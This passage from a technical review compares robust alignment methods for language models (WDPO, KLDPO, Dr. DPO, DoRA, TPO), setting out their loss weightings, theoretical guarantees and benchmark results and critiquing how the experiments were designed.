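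A third version uses total variation sets. For the three losses above, a radius of 0.1 raises the average to 1.15. In their account of concurrent work, Xu and colleagues note that Mandal and coauthors (2025) developed robust forms of both RLHF and DPO with these sets, with a guarantee about how training converges. Mandal and coauthors use natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour rather than its parameters.

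Xu and colleagues instead ask how many records the robust methods need. They assume a log-linear policy, in which a fixed list of features describes each reply and training adjusts only their weights. They also require the records to vary enough in every feature, under every distribution in the uncertainty set. With $n$ records, the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal robust ones is then at most of order $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes sixteen times as many records for the robust methods and four times as many for DPO. The KL bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. These are upper bounds on the error, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would give a faster rate. The guarantee does not cover users whose preferences lie outside the ball.

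The experiments on WDPO and KLDPO used three kinds of simulated judge. In the first, a reward model scored short texts by GPT-2 for fear and anger. The training labels mostly favoured fear. As the test shifted step by step towards anger, DPO's score fell sharply, while the scores of WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly steady. In the second, a Llama model with one billion parameters was trained on labels from two equally weighted objectives of ArmoRM, a reward model that scores qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately. Its replies were then scored on five objectives, including some not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five, for each of three pairs of training objectives.

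In the third experiment, they used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst of ten replies to each prompt, trained larger Llama models on these pairs, and ran a standard set of ability tests on the trained models. The table gives scores as a share of the maximum. The robust methods used a temperature or penalty weight of 0.005.

| Test | 3B, DPO | 3B, WDPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
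| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Varied hard tasks (BBH) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

WDPO wasn't run on the largest model because it would have taken too much computation. KLDPO's gains on instructions and mathematics are large, but so is its loss on multistep reasoning with the 8B model. None of these tests involves a preference shift in the ordinary sense, since the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on who asks.

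The DPO results also look suspiciously weak. The 8B model scored 0.03 in mathematics after DPO, lower than the 1B model's 0.08. When Jian and Yang trained the same 8B model with plain DPO on different data, it scored 0.20 in mathematics and 0.75 on instructions, about as well as KLDPO did here. Part of KLDPO's advantage may therefore come from damage that this DPO run did to the model. This explains less of the gap at 3B, where Jian and Yang's DPO model scored 0.62 on instructions, still well below KLDPO's 0.74.

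### Wrong labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from the opposite worry, that judges sometimes mark the wrong reply as better. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

$$-\beta'\ln\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big],$$

where $\beta'$ is a temperature with a default value of 1. Each training step computes the losses as before but weights every record in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$, with a minus sign in the exponent. This takes one extra line of code. The table compares the weights for the same three records, with both temperatures at 1.

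| Loss | Probability the policy gave to the judge's choice | Weight in DPO | Weight in KLDPO | Weight in Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 14% | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average loss | | 0.97 | 1.55 | 0.54 |

Plain DPO already gives the most weight to badly predicted records, because the gradient of a record's loss $\ell$ with respect to its margin has magnitude $1-e^{-\ell}$, which grows with $\ell$. The third record contributes 56% of the total gradient magnitude in DPO, 84% in KLDPO and 23% in Dr. DPO.

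The weights run in opposite directions because Wu and colleagues maximise the average log-likelihood over the distributions near the data. A record's log-likelihood is minus its loss, so they pick the distribution with the lowest loss, whereas KLDPO picks the one with the highest. Their distribution is therefore the most favourable one, although they call it the worst case. Their method corresponds to the optimistic max-max problem that Satia and Lave solved for MDPs alongside the max-min one.

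With enough data, the guarantee limits the loss under an "ideal" distribution, in which every pair has the right label, to roughly the Dr. DPO loss. This bound can't hold for every distribution within the radius, because the training distribution is one of them, and in the example its average loss is 0.97, above the Dr. DPO loss of 0.73.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies in part of Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with human preferences. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the altered dataset and measured the percentage of unaltered test pairs it ranked correctly. The comparison includes rDPO, a method by Chowdhury and coauthors that corrects the loss for an assumed rate of wrong labels.

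| Labels swapped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads DPO by 2.6 points with no labels swapped and by 3.6 points with 40% swapped, so most of its advantage exists without added noise. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original data already contain wrong labels. That is plausible, but the weighting might also help for some other reason.

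They also asked GPT-4 to choose between the model's replies and the preferred replies in the dataset. With no labels swapped, Dr. DPO won 56.7% of the time and DPO 54.4%. With 40% of the labels swapped, DPO fell to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO rose to 61.7%. Wrong labels shouldn't make a model better, so these win rates probably vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the labels. With LLaMA2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of the time, rDPO 60.5% and DPO 59.1%.

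Wu and colleagues treat poor example replies in the first stage of training as a separate kind of noise. They argue that DPO's own $\beta$ protects against it, since a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from a bad reference policy. In a test on film reviews, $\beta=0.01$ did better than $\beta=0.1$ when all the first-stage examples were low quality.

### A neglected preference or a mistake

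The record with a loss of 2.0 may come from a judge in a minority obscured by the rest of the data, or from a judge who clicked the wrong button. The record should get more weight in the first case and less in the second, but the loss is the same in both.

Suppose 90% of judges truly prefer the first of two replies, 10% prefer the second, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. Then 18% of the records favour the second reply, half of them because the judge preferred it and half because the label is wrong. KLDPO gives more weight to both kinds of record and Dr. DPO gives less weight to both, so a developer who picks either method is making an assumption about why judges disagree with the policy.

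Extra information can help separate random mistakes from the preferences of a neglected minority. Random mistakes occur equally across groups, while the minority's preferences are concentrated among its members. Random mistakes therefore affect group-level weights less than record-level weights, provided the groups match the real differences of opinion. Asking a judge the same question again, or asking several judges from one group, would also help, because real preferences, unlike mistakes, usually recur.

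Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, use a classifier instead. They warn that under KL weights a few mislabelled records with very large losses can dominate training. Their method, DoRA, multiplies each loss by a score $\tilde h_i$ that estimates how closely the record resembles trusted human data, and then minimises

$$\lambda\ln\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\tilde h_i\ell_i/\lambda}\Big].$$

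The classifiers learn their scores before preference training begins, and each training step computes this loss on a batch of records. If the scores for the three records above are 1, 1 and 0.2, the third record's weight falls from 0.70 to 0.32. But the classifiers learn from the replies marked as preferred in the dataset. If a minority's preferences are rare among those replies, the classifiers may give them low scores too, and the minority would lose the protection that KL weights were meant to provide.

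### Several shifts at once

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, uses three radii to limit shifts in labels, prompts and group proportions. Its training objective has a separate part for each radius.

The part for labels has an exact formula. If the adversary may flip a label with a probability of up to $\rho$, the worst-case loss of a record with margin $m$ is

$$-\ln\sigma(m)+\rho\max\{m,0\}.$$

This is lowest at $m=\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho$ is between 0 and one half, so the best margin is 2.94 at $\rho=0.05$ and 1.39 at $\rho=0.2$. Unlike in plain DPO, the margin therefore stops growing even if every judge chose the same reply. This part also does not change the loss of badly predicted records, whereas KLDPO and Dr. DPO do.

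For prompts, TPO changes the *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. Write $\bar\ell_i(\delta)$ for the label-robust loss of record $i$ after a change $\delta$ in its embedding. With the same settings for every group, the objective is, up to a constant,

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega}\ \sum_g \frac{\omega_g}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ \max_{\delta}\Big[\bar\ell_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big],$$

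where $n_g$ is the number of records in group $g$, $\gamma$ is the adversary's price for changing a prompt, and the group weights $\omega$ must stay within a total variation radius of the training proportions. Each training step has three parts:

1. Change the embedding of every prompt in the batch slightly, in the direction that raises its loss.
2. Raise the weights of groups with high losses, and move the weights back inside the radius if they have left it.
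3. Take a gradient step on the policy, with the changed prompts and the new weights held fixed.

TPO only approximates the true worst case. It fixes $\gamma$ in advance instead of finding the best value at every step, and the main experiments took only one gradient step for $\delta$ instead of searching fully for the most harmful one. A changed embedding may also not correspond to any prompt a person could type, as Jian and Yang acknowledge. On two large graphics processors, training a 1B model with all three parts switched on took about 15 minutes longer than training it with DPO, and about ten of those minutes were spent changing the prompts.

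The statistical guarantee resembles those of KLDPO and WDPO. It assumes a log-linear policy and bounds the error at order $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If that group supplies 3% of the records, the bound is about 2.4 times larger than if it used the size of the whole dataset. Defining many small groups to improve fairness therefore weakens the guarantee for all of them.

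### Tests by developers of rival methods

Jian and Yang compared most of these methods on one benchmark. As in the GPT-2 experiment of Xu and colleagues, a simulated judge scored short texts for fear and anger. An algorithm sorted the texts into six clusters, which served as the groups. In training, most of the data came from a few clusters, and anger had a weight of 20%. In the combined test, all the clusters were equally common, anger had a weight of 80%, and synonyms replaced up to one word per prompt. The table shows the percentage of pairs each policy ranked correctly, on average and in the worst group. TPO with only its group part switched on includes the group method of Ramesh and colleagues as a special case.

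| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B: average / worst group | LLaMA-3.2-1B: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6 / 76.4 | 87.4 / 82.6 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.3 / 75.2 | 85.5 / 79.1 |
| WDPO | 84.2 / 78.8 | 86.7 / 81.2 |
| TPO, group part only | 82.1 / 76.1 | 87.5 / 82.9 |
| TPO | 85.3 / 79.9 | 88.3 / 83.2 |

TPO comes first in every column, though on the LLaMA model its lead over DPO is about as large as the variation between training runs. Jian and Yang designed the test to present TPO, so the comparison between the older methods and plain DPO is more informative. WDPO beats DPO on one model and loses to it on the other. Dr. DPO does worse than DPO on both, which fits its purpose of handling wrong labels, because the test changes the judge's preferences and adds no wrong labels. The group part alone hardly changes the worst group's accuracy, perhaps because preferences don't conflict between clusters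 of similar texts as they do between groups of people.

The shift also does little harm. When only the judge changes, from 20% anger to 80%, plain DPO's average accuracy on the LLaMA model falls from 88.8% to 86.9%. A test with such a small loss can't show much about protection against the severe shifts that motivate these methods. TPO's gains were larger on models with three billion parameters, where it beat DPO by an average of 4.0 points on Qwen and 5.2 on LLaMA across the four shifted tests.

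In a separate test with deliberately flipped labels, the best method depended on how the attacker chose which pairs to flip. rDPO, which is designed for random flips, did best when the attacker chose pairs at random. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones.

The same paper reports the ability tests for a 1B model trained on UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts. The average scores were 28.3 for DPO, 28.0 for WDPO, 29.0 for Dr. DPO and 28.8 for TPO. On instructions, WDPO scored 47.9 and DPO 51.3, whereas Xu and colleagues had found WDPO slightly ahead of DPO at this size. The training data differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but WDPO's advantage evidently doesn't carry over between datasets.

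Zhu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic HH without swapping any labels. It won 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral-7B, against 74.8% for DPO, and 73.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, against 72.9% for DPO. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, which was between one and two points, so the test found no benefit. The highest win rates were 77.8% for rDPO on Mistral and 75.4% for DoRA on Llama. On Mistral, rDPO lost 20.0% of comparisons and DoRA lost 21.4%, although Zhu and colleagues write that DoRA had the lowest rate of lost comparisons of all the methods.

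The largest model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models may predict minority preferences better from context, which would leave less for reweighting to correct. They may also fit incorrect labels more closely, which would make KL weights riskier. Most of the evidence on preference shift comes from reward models that stand in for people. A more convincing experiment would train on one population's choices and ask a different population to judge what the trained model writes. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jian and Yang did this.
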